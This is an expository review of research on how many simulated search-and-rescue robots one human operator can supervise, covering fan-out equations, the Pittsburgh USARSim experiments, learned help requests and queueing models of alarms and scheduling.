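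The number of robots in use therefore still rose between teams of six and teams of eight, after the number of objects had stopped rising. As Crandall and Cummings point out, the active count includes any robot that is doing something, whether or not it is useful. Their own active count for the teams of eight was also about 4, at the lower end of the four to six robots with which people scored best. The method requires operators to have robots to spare, and those with smaller teams had none, so their estimates were lower.

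### When the task runs out of work

Fan-out can also be low because of task saturation. According to Olsen and Goodrich, this happens when there are too few targets or when the space is too crowded for the robots to spread out. If only two targets exist, for example, a third robot adds nothing.

In Olsen and Wood's early tests, the robots were crowded because they all started in the top left corner of the maze. Only a few could work at the edge of the explored area at once. As that edge grew longer, there was room for more, but operators concentrated on the robots in front and left the others in the corner. Nobody worked with the robots for more than two hours, so there was no time to teach people how to bring the others forward. Olsen and Wood solved the problem by spacing the robots evenly around the outside of the maze, which they admit is less realistic for a search.

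Rescue teams are more used to the corner start, because robots that enter an apartment block through its one usable door start together and have to pass each other in the corridor. The fan-outs in the tables are therefore probably higher than the same operators would have achieved if the same robots had started from a single entrance.

Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, give some idea of how much sharing a route lowers fan-out. They simulated vehicles that needed an operator's full attention on certain stretches, such as traffic circles, and scheduled them so that no two needed it at once. They measured fan-out as how much faster the whole group arrived than if the vehicles had gone one at a time. When the difficult stretches made up 30% of the route, Olsen and Wood's equation predicted a fan-out of 3.3. The simulation gave 2.8 when the vehicles took different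 routes and 2.3 when they all took the same one. No people took part, so the shortfall comes from scheduling alone.

Saturation also depends on what the operator already knows. When the whole maze was visible from the start, operators only had to plan routes to the targets and ran out of work for the robots much sooner, so Olsen and Wood hid the unexplored areas in the races. Even then, the number of active plan robots dropped as the targets ran out, though it stayed above the number of targets left because the last one or two could be in any unsearched area. This drop near the end lowers fan-out, which is averaged over the whole run.

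In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo saw saturation when they added people. Operators, alone or in pairs, used six robots to search five simulated buildings for bombs, and software counted the robots under active control every 30 seconds. A lone operator averaged 3.47 robots, and each member of a pair averaged 2.19. In 20 minutes, lone operators found five bombs and pairs about seven. The difference in bombs per person was not statistically significant, so Whetten and colleagues conclude that a lower fan-out does not always mean worse performance. But only eight people worked alone on this task, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in bombs found per person.

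In a version that added eight mine-clearing robots, lone operators found 28 mines and pairs found 30.5. Most mines lay near building entrances. Once these were gone, the rest were harder to find and mattered less, which Whetten and colleagues call task diffusion. Members of pairs had attention to spare and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than lone operators did.

Whetten and colleagues then used a computer model to study the value of spare attention. Their simulated operator could manage at most ten robots, but the team did best with five, which left half of the operator's capacity free. The operator used the free time to return to robots before their performance had dropped far. The model assumes that performance rises and falls linearly, so real teams should not rely on the figure of one half. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason to keep the number of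 robots well below the maximum even when there is plenty to search.

### What the mazes left out

Because Olsen and Wood's robots never crashed, operators could trust them more than anyone should trust a real robot, and trust lengthens activity time. Olsen and Wood argue that real robots would have different activity times but that the equation would still hold. That may be right, but fan-outs would be lower with real robots. One of the licensed pilots who tested drone fleets for Xu and colleagues said that five drones would be comfortable in the real world, that ten would be "pushing it", and that they would fly 15 only in a simulator.

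The mazes also made targets easy to find, because a robot only had to touch one. Operators did not have to study camera pictures or recognise survivors under dust and debris, as they did in later simulated rescue missions. In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, a city search took the place of recognition, and people who found the cities faster tended to score higher. Some of them thought their search speed decided their results.

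## Simulated rescue missions with survivors to find

In a real search, the operator has to spot survivors in camera images while also moving the robots. The maze experiments left out spotting survivors. Between 2006 and 2011, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University had people do both jobs in simulated buildings and measured which one limits the number of robots a person can manage.

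### The simulator and the task

The experiments ran in USARSim, a simulator of rescue robots and damaged buildings that the Pittsburgh group built on a commercial game engine. Its robots can get stuck on debris or roll over, and it generates camera video and laser range data. Wang and Lewis, in *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, list six earlier experiments with several robots. Five used two-dimensional simulators, and the tasks were navigation or capture the flag rather than search. Searching by camera makes switching between robots harder because each camera shows a different place, whereas an operator can steer several robots from one map.

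Operators saw a small picture from every robot, a large one from the robot they had selected, and a map that the robots built together from laser scans. They moved robots mainly by placing waypoints. To mark a survivor, the operator had to spot the person on video, work out where the robot was and which way its camera pointed, and find the matching place on the map. Lewis and Sycara's *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams* therefore uses the accuracy of the marks as an indirect measure of situation awareness.

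In the team-size experiments, a survivor counted as found if the operator marked a spot within 2 metres of them. This margin is generous for a squad that has to cut through concrete. In one experiment with four robots, people found an average of 4.5 survivors by this rule, but only 2.7 if the mark had to be within 75 cm.

### Four, eight and twelve robots

For the main experiment on team size, the researchers divided 45 people into three groups of 15. One group did the full task. An exploration group only had to cover as much ground as possible, and a video group only looked for survivors while the robots followed recorded paths. Everyone worked with 4, 8 and 12 robots in turn. The building was a maze-like hall with many rooms, cluttered with chairs, desks, cabinets and bricks.

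For those recordings, the researchers used a typical run from the exploration group for each team size. Paths from the full-task group would have revealed where the survivors were, because they included a stop wherever an operator had marked one. Paths from planning software would probably have covered more ground than people did, because the software doesn't pause at every waypoint. The researchers let the video group pause a robot to mark a survivor.

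| Group | Area covered | Survivors found with 12 robots | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | Similar to exploration group | Half as many as video group | Similar to exploration group |
| Exploration | Similar to full-task group | Not part of the job | Similar to full-task group |
| Video | Fixed by the recorded paths | Twice as many as full-task group | Much lower |

In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008), Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues found that people doing the full task performed better with eight robots than with four or twelve. Workload rose with each increase in team size, and performance per robot fell. According to Lewis and Sycara, the number of survivors found peaked sharply at eight robots, and the area covered peaked there less sharply.

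Velagapudi and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier estimates that one person can directly control at most 8 to 12 robots. The upper end of that range seems too high for this task, since people did worse with 12 robots than with eight. Nobody tested six or ten, so the best team size could be below or above eight.

*How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) reports the full-task result in almost the same words. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) describes the same three conditions and team sizes. All three papers probably draw on one experiment, so they should not count as separate confirmations of the limit.

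### Driving used up the operator's attention

People who did not have to look for survivors explored about the same area as the full-task group, which suggests that looking was not the main demand on operators' attention. With 12 robots, people who did not have to drive found twice as many survivors as the full-task group. Wang and colleagues conclude that navigation limits the number of robots one operator can manage and is the best part of the job to automate.

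The video group also marked survivors more accurately, although one might expect people to know a robot's position better if they had chosen its route. In both groups, accuracy fell as the number of robots grew.

*Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) tested a way to make monitoring easier. Instead of sending live video, each robot took a panorama at the end of its route, and the operator looked through the stored pictures when there was time. The operator could then no longer miss a survivor by looking at another robot at the wrong moment. The researchers thought this might help most in large teams, but overall performance was very similar with both displays for teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. Operators marked survivors slightly more accurately with live video, perhaps because they could drive closer to them. With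 both displays, operators still had to plan every route, which was the main bottleneck.

### Software that chooses the routes

The next experiment replaced the recorded paths with a real planner. Each of 60 pairs of operators had 24 robots. Half the pairs set waypoints, and the others had software to choose the routes. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien analyse the 30 pairs in which both people could control any robot.

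The planner worked from the map all the robots had built so far. It proposed places to visit and estimated how much unknown space a robot would reveal from each. It gave less value to places where another robot was already going. It then searched for the route that would reveal the most. Because it used only laser data, it could not take camera angles into account as a person might.

| Average per pair in 25 minutes | People set waypoints | Software chose routes |
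|---|---|---|
| Survivors found | 12.33 | 15.86 |
| Area explored (m²) | 639 | 730 |
| Times a survivor left the picture unmarked | 43 | 70 |
| Seconds from selecting a robot to marking a survivor | 18.6 | 31.4 |

The planner helped mainly by keeping the robots moving. Pairs who set waypoints gave an average of 7.66 robots one set of instructions and then abandoned them, and 4.26 robots never received any. Up to half of the fleet therefore did little or nothing, so the nominal figure of 12 robots per person overstates how many each person managed.

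Pairs with the planner found 29% more survivors but explored only 14% more ground, so the larger area accounts for about half of the gain. Wang and colleagues, however, attribute the entire gain to the larger area, because the number of survivors found per square metre did not differ significantly. Lewis and Sycara, who cover all 60 pairs, report that automation raised the number of survivors found without a significant difference in the area explored. Some of the gain probably came from people having more time to watch the video.

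The effect of automatic planning on situation awareness is harder to judge. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, suggest that it may weaken awareness, since people using it took longer to mark a survivor after selecting a robot. They had not chosen the robot's route, so they first had to work out where it was. But they marked survivors sooner once the survivors appeared on camera, and their marks were 22% closer to the right place. Lewis and Sycara suspect that people using automatic planning simply worked differently, watching the small pictures more and the map less.

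They also failed to mark more survivors before they left the picture. The operators may have watched just as carefully, since robots that never stop bring more survivors into view than parked robots do, but the misses do mean that watching had become difficult. The planner's robots explored as much ground without human help as the others did with it, so the operators could have neglected the driving almost completely. The 2003 fan-out equation implies that one person could manage an enormous number of robots in that case.

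The equation doesn't capture the limit here because a survivor stays on camera for much less time than a robot can drive alone. Suppose a survivor is in view for 12 seconds and the operator needs one second to check each picture. The operator can check at most 12 robots before the survivor disappears, and checking all 12 leaves no time to mark anybody. In a camera search, the useful neglect time is how long the operator can ignore the picture, however well the robot drives.

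### When more autonomy makes a small team worse

Automation had not always helped. Wang and Lewis review four experiments from 2002 to 2005, mostly with two to four robots that did not cooperate. More autonomous robots left people with less work, but the teams performed worse. The software did the job worse than a person would have, and with so few robots, the person had time to do it.

Wang and Lewis expected the opposite result in larger teams. Suppose, for example, that one person can keep three robots fully productive by hand, and software can run any number of robots at 70% of that productivity. With three robots, manual control produces 3 units of work and automation produces 2.1. With 12 robots, manual control still produces 3 because nine robots stand idle, but automation produces 8.4. Automation produces more than manual control in any team of five or more robots.

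Wang and Lewis supported their expectation with Olsen and Wood's mazes, where the most autonomous robots had the highest fan-out. This evidence is only indirect, because those figures count active robots rather than finished searches. The 24-robot experiment is better evidence, because its planner was real software that chose less natural paths than people do, and operators still found more survivors with it. The video group in the team-size experiment provides little evidence about the reversal, because its robots followed paths a person had chosen, which removed the drawback of poorer navigation.

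A proper test would use the same robots and building throughout and vary both autonomy and team size. None of these experiments did that with a real planner. The reversal is plausible, but the team size at which it occurs is unknown. With a better planner, it would occur with fewer robots.

### Three robots that divide up the building

Wang and Lewis's own experiment complicates the explanation, because autonomy already helped with a team of three. Fourteen people with no experience controlling robots searched two simulated arenas for 20 minutes each. Each arena contained 14 survivors, along with mirrors, blinds and wire grids to confuse the operator and pipes and bricks to obstruct the robots.

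*Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, by Wang, Lewis and Scerri, describes how the robots cooperated through software proxies, programs that represented each robot and the operator and coordinated with one another. A robot's proxy looked for unexplored areas in the laser data, planned a route to one, and exchanged plans with the other proxies so that two robots did not search the same place. The operator could interrupt any robot to change its route, drive it or turn its camera, and the robot then resumed exploring.

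Each operator worked once with cooperating robots and once with robots that stopped after every command. The researchers also ran the cooperating robots 16 times in each arena without an operator. Since the software could not recognise survivors, they counted a survivor as detected if the person was on camera for at least two seconds and filled at least a ninth of the small picture.

The robots without an operator explored more ground than people did with manual control, but detected fewer survivors. They found a median of 5 of the 14, compared with 7 and 8 in the two arenas when people took part. The gap depends partly on the detection rule, because a person can recognise a survivor who fills less of the picture than the rule requires. Still, area explored is a poor substitute for survivors found, because a robot can map a room but miss the survivors in it if its camera is pointing at the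 ceiling, as sometimes happened after a collision.

People explored more with cooperating robots than with manually controlled ones. They also seemed to find more survivors, but this result is less certain. Wang and Lewis report a p-value of 0.088, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Wang, Lewis and Scerri report 0.044 for what appear to be the same 14 people, half as large because they tested only for an improvement. Counting the two papers as separate experiments would overstate the evidence.

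The cooperating robots also planned their own paths, which the manually controlled robots did not do, so Wang, Lewis and Scerri don't attribute the benefit to cooperation alone.

Wang and Lewis think autonomy helped this small team because, in a search, the software can steer while the person looks for survivors. In pure navigation, either the person or the software steers at any moment, so handing over control loses the person's judgement. If that is right, performance in the earlier experiments was worse with autonomy partly because the person had nothing useful to do with the time saved.

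Operators switched between robots more often when the robots cooperated, and those who switched more found more survivors. In the cooperative mode, switching accounted for 54% of the variation between operators in the number of survivors found. Rapid switching gives an operator more chances to see a survivor before the robot moves on, but more skilled operators may also switch faster. With manual control, operators who set too few or too many waypoints found fewer survivors.

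### Robots that have to act together

The robots in these searches only had to keep out of one another's way. In other tasks, a robot can stop making progress because the operator has not yet moved its partner. The Pittsburgh group measured this with coordination demand, the share of a robot's neglect time that the operator must spend on its partners to keep them in step with it:

coordination demand = time spent on partners / neglect time.

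Coordination demand is 0 for an independent robot and 1 if the partners take up all of the neglect time. The ground robot that needs 20 seconds of attention and then works alone for 100 has a fan-out of 6. If a partner needs 40 of those 100 seconds, the coordination demand is 0.4. The remaining 60 seconds leave time for three independent robots at 20 seconds each, so the operator can manage five robots in all. With a coordination demand of 1, the operator can manage only the robot and its partner.

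Pushing a box with two robots is the extreme case. In one simulated test, none of the 14 people who drove both robots by hand had any time for a simple matching task. Setting waypoints instead gave them some free time, because both robots could then move at once. Coordination took more attention when the robots were different models, because the faster one kept pulling ahead.

Robots in a search can depend on each other less tightly. Another 19 people in Pittsburgh each directed three robots that could map but had no cameras, and three with cameras that could not map. To mark a survivor, they had to bring a camera robot into an area that a mapping robot had covered. They explored more and found more survivors when the mapping robots had a range of 20 metres instead of 5. When software made each short-range mapping robot follow a camera robot, people spent less time controlling the robots,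 and the coordination demand of the camera robots fell. They may also have found more survivors, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Coordination demand did not predict how many survivors each person found, possibly because it measures how people divide their time between robots but not whether they send the robots to sensible places. A low value can also be a bad sign. One participant's demand for the camera robots was only 0.06 because that person was ignoring some of the six robots.

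*Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* describes a class of tasks in which the human has to manage the coordination and the complexity grows faster than the number of robots. This can happen when robots have to be coordinated in pairs. Three robots form three pairs and six form 15, so doubling the team can create five times as many pairs. Software that coordinates the pairs would keep the operator's work from growing this way.

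But software that coordinates a complicated plan can be hard to follow. Wang and Lewis cite a simulated firefighting experiment in which human intervention made a cooperating team perform worse, apparently because the operators could not track how the team's activities depended on one another. In capture-the-flag experiments with up to eight robots, by contrast, operators succeeded more often when they assigned ready-made team plans than when they gave each robot its own waypoints. Operators are most likely to help when they understand the plan well enough to predict what a change will do.

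### Measuring three parts of the operator's job

Even with independent robots, interaction time and neglect time leave out a good deal. A short visit may achieve little, and two robots with the same neglect time can do very different amounts of work before they reach the threshold. An operator can also handle each visit well but keep choosing the wrong robot. Crandall and Cummings therefore proposed three classes of measure:

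- *Interaction efficiency* covers how long a visit takes and how well the robot performs during it.
- *Neglect efficiency* covers how long the robot can work alone and how well it performs during that time.
- *Attention allocation efficiency* covers how well the operator divides time among robots, including how long it takes to choose one and how often the choice is the right one.

The researchers judged whether a choice was right by simulating the results of different ways of choosing and comparing the best one with what people did. The third class matters because interaction time alone had been little indication that people with more robots were choosing worse.

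They also compared four ways of predicting the best team size. The active-robot count and the 2003 equation both needed timings from large teams. Cummings and Mitchell's version of the equation, which adds wait time, gave more consistent predictions, but all of them were below the four to six robots that had worked best. If the ground robot works alone for 100 seconds, waits 30 seconds and then receives 20 seconds of attention, this version lowers its fan-out from 6 to 3, even though the robot still takes only 20 seconds of the operator's time. The fourth method, which also used the robots' performance, predicted a best size of three robots from the data for most team sizes and five from the data for teams of six.

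Crandall and Cummings then built a computer model of how people chose, helped and neglected robots in teams of one size, and ran it thousands of times to predict the results for other team sizes. The model followed the general trend but tended to predict slightly fewer objects collected and more robots lost than when people controlled the teams. Predictions based on two-robot teams were least accurate for much larger teams.

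The best team size also depended on the scoring, which gave a lost robot the same weight as a collected object. Few rescuers would value a robot as highly as a person, so if each object stood for a survivor, the larger teams would look better despite their losses.

### From the simulator to a damaged building

Engineers have compared USARSim's robots and sensors with real ones and found close agreement. This is evidence that it simulates individual robots accurately, but it does not show that an operator at a disaster would manage as many robots as a participant in Pittsburgh. The participants were mostly students and others from the university community, with no experience of controlling robots. Trained operators might do better, although they would also be more tired and under more pressure. The simulated missions also did not require participants to fetch broken robots or change their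 batteries.

The simulated buildings were also tidier than rubble. The researchers spread survivors evenly through the rooms, so searching more floor usually gave the robots more people to find. Real survivors may be concentrated in a few rooms, so a robot could search a whole wing and find nobody. In Crandall and Cummings's maze, the robots always had their exact locations. Crandall and Cummings say the results do not generalise to teams with real robots, though they believe the three classes of measure do.

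More recent experiments have not filled this gap. In 2026, for example, Xu and colleagues tested drone pilots in another simulation, but the pilots inspected known points rather than searching for survivors. Software that recognises people in video could now take over some of the watching that limited the Pittsburgh operators. Its usefulness would depend on how often it misses someone under dust and debris and how many false detections the operator has to check.

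The benefit of automatic driving is probably the hardest result to transfer to real rescues. Wang, Lewis and Chien had expected their 24 robots to get stuck often in the cluttered office hall, but the robots explored it well without help. In a collapsed building, with loose debris and gaps barely wider than a robot, the operator would have to free robots far more often and, while doing so, would miss what the other robots' cameras showed.

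## Robots that ask for help

An operator with a dozen robots spends much of the time checking which are still moving. Help requests, signals that robots send when they need a human, can replace most of this checking. The number of robots one person can manage then depends on how often the robots send requests and how long each one takes to handle.

### What happens during a request

Suppose the tracked robot in the apartment block is searching by itself. If its tracks turn while its position stays the same, it is probably stuck. If its software detects a shape that might be a person, somebody needs to look at the image. In both cases the robot sends a request, and its tile on the operator's screen changes colour.

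If the operator is busy with another robot, the request waits. The operator then selects the robot that asked for help, works out where it is, and either steers it clear or judges the picture. Once the operator hands back control, the robot resumes its search.

A stuck robot achieves nothing while it waits for help. A robot that may have found a survivor can save the picture with its location and drive on, but the operator then has to send it back to see the possible survivor from another side.

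Requests for help mainly reduce the time an operator spends monitoring the robots and choosing which one to help. They don't make a stuck robot easier to free, and the operator may take longer to understand its situation if they haven't been watching it.

The software also has to detect that something is wrong. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues consider it plausible that robots can report when they are unable to move or are tilted unsafely. A dirty camera is harder to detect, and a robot with dust on its lens may wrongly report a room as empty.

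### From dialogue to learned requests

The idea that robots should ask for help is older than most of the experiments on fan-out. In *Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999) proposed that a remotely operated robot should work as a peer and make requests of the human, who would not always be in charge. Their design treats the person as "an imprecise, limited source of information", much like a noisy sensor, so software built on this principle has to handle late and wrong answers.

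*Robot, Asker of Questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) reports a later user study in which dialogue helped people understand the robot's problems. It also concludes that human help is a limited resource that needs careful management. Careful management matters more when several robots need help from the same person. *Multi-robot remote driving with collaborative control* (Fong, Grange and colleagues, 2001) combined the dialogue with waypoints so that one operator could drive several vehicles.

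Goldie Nejat's group at the University of Toronto used reinforcement learning to teach robots when to ask for help. In this method, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to choose the actions that bring higher rewards. Doroodgar, Liu and Nejat (2014) describe a controller that lets one rescue robot share navigation, exploration and victim identification with its operator. The group's *Learning based semi-autonomous control for robots in urban search and rescue* introduced a version for teams of robots.

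Hong, Igharoro and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human-Robot Teams for Learning-Based Semi-autonomous Control*, tested the approach with up to 20 simulated robots. Their controller splits the mission into a hierarchy of smaller tasks. The top level assigns robots to different areas. Within an area, each robot either explores or examines a possible victim, and both tasks use a lower-level task that steers the robot around obstacles.

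Getting human help is a task in the same hierarchy, with two levels. At the low level the operator takes over the steering. At the high level the operator decides where to explore or whether a shape is a person. When comparing tasks, the controller estimates

value of a task = expected reward during the task + expected reward afterwards.

Later rewards still count, though somewhat less than immediate ones, so asking for help can be worthwhile for what the robot can do once it is free, even if the request itself earns little.

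A necessary request earns 10 points and an unnecessary one loses 10. Marking a real victim also earns 10, a false mark loses 10, and a collision loses 20. If only the immediate reward counted, asking would be worthwhile when a request was more than 50% likely to be necessary. That threshold seems too high for a possible survivor, because overlooking a person is far worse than wasting a few seconds of the operator's time. If a necessary request earned 90 points, asking would be worthwhile above a 10% chance, but operators would have to check many more false alarms.

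With ten robots, the controller's learning levelled off after about 400,000 individual actions over 20 practice missions. The controller keeps learning during a real mission. When the operator takes over a robot, the controller also records the operator's actions on that robot's map, so that the robot can use the information when it resumes control.

### Five to twenty robots with one operator

Hong and colleagues had 21 engineering students search simulated sites full of concrete piles and overturned furniture. Each student worked with 5, 10, 15 and 20 robots, once driving them all by gamepad and once with the learned controller. There was no time limit. The last two columns of the table, which are not in the paper, show the average floor area explored divided by the average time.

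| Robots | Site (m²) | Time by gamepad (s) | Time with controller (s) | m² per second by gamepad | m² per second with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 288 | 319 | 101 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 544 | 516 | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 944 | 916 | 184 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 1,184 | 1,405 | 195 | 0.7 | 6.1 |

With the gamepad, extra robots did not speed up the search because the operator could drive only one at a time while the others stood still. With the controller, four times as many robots covered ground about twice as fast.

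Waiting for the operator was probably not the main reason the speed did not quadruple. Hong and colleagues found that operators spent a far smaller share of the mission controlling robots when they had the controller, and that this share rose only slightly as the teams grew. A mission ends when the slowest robot finishes, and a larger team is more likely to include a very slow one. If operators still had time to spare with 20 robots, the experiment did not reach the limit of what one person could manage.

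The benefit was mostly speed. The controller's teams found every victim, but people driving by gamepad also found 97% to 98%, because they had no time limit. With a deadline, the gamepad drivers would have found fewer because they were slower. Hong and colleagues enlarged the site each time they added robots, so the results don't show how much sooner 20 robots would finish a given building than ten robots would.

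They don't isolate the effect of asking for help either, because the controller also chose routes, avoided obstacles and recognised victims. It identified them by looking for skin in the camera image, which would work badly on people covered in dust. The students felt less stressed with the controller but found the layout of the site a little harder to picture, rating their sense of it 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.5 with the gamepad.

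A smaller test with 13 people suggests that avoiding places where robots get stuck may matter more than asking for help at the right time. In a heavily cluttered area of 96 m², four robots with the learned controller explored everything, while four with an earlier, non-learning method explored only 61% because they became trapped in corners and rubble piles. Robots that avoid such places send fewer requests for help.

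### How long requests wait

Written out, Cummings and Mitchell's version of the fan-out equation, with wait time (WT), is

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

A robot may wait because the operator is helping another or because the operator has not noticed the problem. An alarm shortens only the second kind of wait. To estimate the first kind, suppose a team has *N* ground robots, and each works for an average of 100 seconds and then needs an average of 20 seconds of help. The actual times vary randomly, so several robots may need help at once.

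This is a finite-source queue, meaning that only a fixed number of robots can send requests and a robot that is already waiting can't send another. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, use the same rule in their simulation of operators and robots. If both times follow an exponential distribution, the standard choice for events that can happen at any moment, the probability that *k* robots are out of action is

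P(*k*) = P(0) × [*N*! / (*N* − *k*)!] × *r*^*k*,

where *r* is service time divided by work time, here 0.2. For six robots, the terms after P(0) are 1, 1.2, 1.2, 0.96, 0.58, 0.23 and 0.05. They add up to 5.21, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so P(0) is 1/5.21, or 19%. The operator is therefore free 19% of the time and busy the other 81%.

An operator completes a visit every 20 seconds while busy, so one who is busy 81% of the time completes a visit about every 24.7 seconds. Each of the six robots therefore gets a visit every 148 seconds on average. In that time, the robot works for 100 seconds, waits for 28 and gets help for 20. On average, 4.0 robots are running.

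| Robots | Average work (s) | Average help (s) | Robots running | Average wait (s) | Operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 20 | 3.0 | 13 | 60% |
| 6 | 100 | 20 | 4.0 | 28 | 81% |
| 8 | 100 | 20 | 4.6 | 52 | 93% |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 4.9 | 84 | 98% |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 7.9 | 35 | 79% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 7.9 | 17 | 79% |

If requests arrived at regular intervals, six robots would keep five running and none would wait. With random timing, an average of four run. Going from six robots to ten adds less than one running robot and triples the wait. The average number running cannot exceed five, however many robots join, because the operator can help only one robot at a time and each visit takes 20 seconds.

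The extended fan-out equation gives about 3 for the team of six and 2 for the team of ten, although 4.0 and 4.9 robots are running. While one robot waits, the operator is helping others, and the equation effectively counts that time more than once. This may be one reason it underestimated the best team size in Crandall and Cummings's maze.

An 84-second wait matters to the search because five of the ten robots are out of action at any moment, though it matters little to a trapped person if getting them out takes hours. Freeing a real robot from debris may also take minutes instead of seconds. If every time in the example were 15 times as long, with 25 minutes of work and 5 minutes of help, five robots would still be out of action, but a request would wait 21 minutes.

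Doubling the work time and halving the visit both raise the number of running robots from 4.9 to 7.9, but requests wait half as long with the shorter visits as with the longer work time. A language model might shorten visits by summarising where a robot is, what it has tried and what it needs. The saving would disappear if the operator had to check every summary against the camera and the map. A convincing summary of a wrong guess could also lead a hurried operator to dismiss a survivor.

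### Whether alarms help people find survivors

The Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon researchers tested alarms in the simulator from their team-size experiments. *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) compared three displays. The first had no alarms, so operators had to notice failed robots on the map or in the small camera pictures. The second showed the state of every robot on a panel. The third showed only the oldest unresolved failure, and the next appeared once the operator had dealt with it.

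Thirty people used each display for 15 minutes with six robots. The robots followed set routes and failed at set points, where the operator had to steer them to the next waypoint. All failures were equally hard to fix.

| Average | No alarms | All alarms | One alarm at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time before operators selected failed robots (s) | 1,210 | 933 | 1,120 |
| Total time before operators selected robots with a survivor in view (s) | 1,559 | 1,303 | 1,548 |
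| Time from selecting a robot to marking a survivor (s) | 14.9 | 17.6 | 16.0 |

With all the alarms visible, people noticed failures 23% sooner than without alarms. They also noticed survivors 16% sooner, although nothing alerted them to survivors. This was probably because they no longer had to check whether every robot was moving. But they took longer to mark a survivor after selecting a robot, which suggests they were less familiar with its surroundings.

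Alarms improved parts of the operator's work, but the number of survivors found, the area covered and the workload did not differ significantly between the displays. The experiment may have limited the benefit of faster repairs because it used only six robots and their routes were fixed. The benefit could be larger in a bigger team, where checking every robot takes more time.

### Choosing which request comes first

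First-come order is simple and seems fair, but it can leave several robots idle while the operator works on one difficult repair. Suppose two robots stop at the same time, one needing 10 seconds of help and the other 60. If the operator starts with the longer job, the robots are out of action for 60 and 70 seconds, a total of 130. Starting with the shorter job reduces the total to 80 seconds, 10 for one robot and 70 for the other. Doing the shortest job first is known to maximise the number of jobs completed in queues like this.

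*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this works when the person doing the jobs also has to look for survivors. Thirty people supervised eight robots that could fail in four ways: getting stuck, responding to commands two or three seconds late, sending a frozen camera picture or no longer updating their position on the map. In an earlier trial with ten other people, map failures took the longest to fix because operators used the map to steer to the next waypoint.

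| Average in 15 minutes | Operator chooses from all alarms | Software shows the quickest repair | Software shows the oldest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Survivors on camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Wrong or duplicate marks | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Again, the number of survivors found did not differ significantly. People who could choose from all the alarms resolved the most failures but overlooked the most survivors, even though participants knew that finding survivors was their main task. Picking a robot takes attention away from the cameras, and a panel of warnings may make repairs seem more urgent than they are.

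Chien and colleagues concluded from this experiment that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively, since the quickest-repair display was close to the best on most measures and never the worst. Lewis and colleagues point out that this display should have beaten free choice if people could follow the software's order without becoming less efficient, but it did not. Both conclusions fit the results with eight robots, where the software's order did little harm but did not bring the gain that queueing theory predicts.

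One explanation was that the software made operators switch between distant robots, so they had to learn about new surroundings each time. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues measured the distance between each selected robot and the previous one. Operators who chose robots themselves did not switch between closer robots than those who followed the software. Distance therefore does not explain the result. People may instead work less efficiently when they can't choose what to do next.

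Gao and colleagues found a similar difference between suggesting a switch and forcing one. In some sessions, a beep and a message suggested moving to another robot after an operator had spent 30 seconds on one. In others, the system also switched the operator to a random robot five seconds later. Among pairs who had divided the robots between them, survivors were on camera for an average of 88 seconds before the operators marked them with the suggestion alone, 103 seconds with no prompt and 129 seconds with the forced switch. The number of survivors found stayed about the same.

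In the alarm experiments, only robot failures entered the queue. A rescue team would also want requests about possible survivors, probably ahead of repairs. In the queue example, suppose one request in ten from the team of ten robots concerns a possible survivor and takes as long to handle as any other. If the operator takes requests in the order they arrive, it waits 84 seconds on average. Taking it as soon as the current visit ends cuts its average wait to about 21 seconds and raises the wait for other requests from 84 seconds to about 91.

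Handling requests about possible survivors first delays the other requests only a little, because requests about possible survivors are rare. If the recognition software flagged every coat on a hook, half the queue might have priority, and a real survivor could wait behind many false alarms. The software could also sort possible survivors by how certain it was, but people under debris are hard to recognise, so some of them would end up at the back.

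Priority matters most for requests that expire. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, a request disappears if the operator does not respond before the survivor leaves the camera's view. Saving the picture and its position keeps the request from expiring.

In *Optimal Real-time Scheduling of Human Attention for a Human and Multi-robot Collaboration*, Yao and Zhang use a more elaborate rule, which calculates the schedule that maximises the whole team's performance when several robots request help at once. To use such a rule in a rescue, the rescuers would have to specify how much a possible survivor matters compared with a stuck robot. Since people do badly when software forces them to switch, the software should probably recommend an order and let the operator override it.

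### False alarms and unreported failures

False alarms use up the operator's time even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the six robots in the example each send one false request for every real one, and stop until the operator has checked it. Each robot then works for an average of 50 seconds between requests. If a false alarm takes as long to check as a real problem, the number of running robots falls from 4.0 to 2.4 and the average wait rises from 28 to 53 seconds. A false alarm that the operator can dismiss with one look at a picture wastes much less time.

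Missed failures shorten the queue, so the operator's screen shows fewer problems even though the search is getting worse. If one failure in ten goes unreported, the team of six will have its first unreported failure after about four minutes on average. That robot then stands still until somebody notices, which may take a long time if the operator has learned to rely on the alarms.

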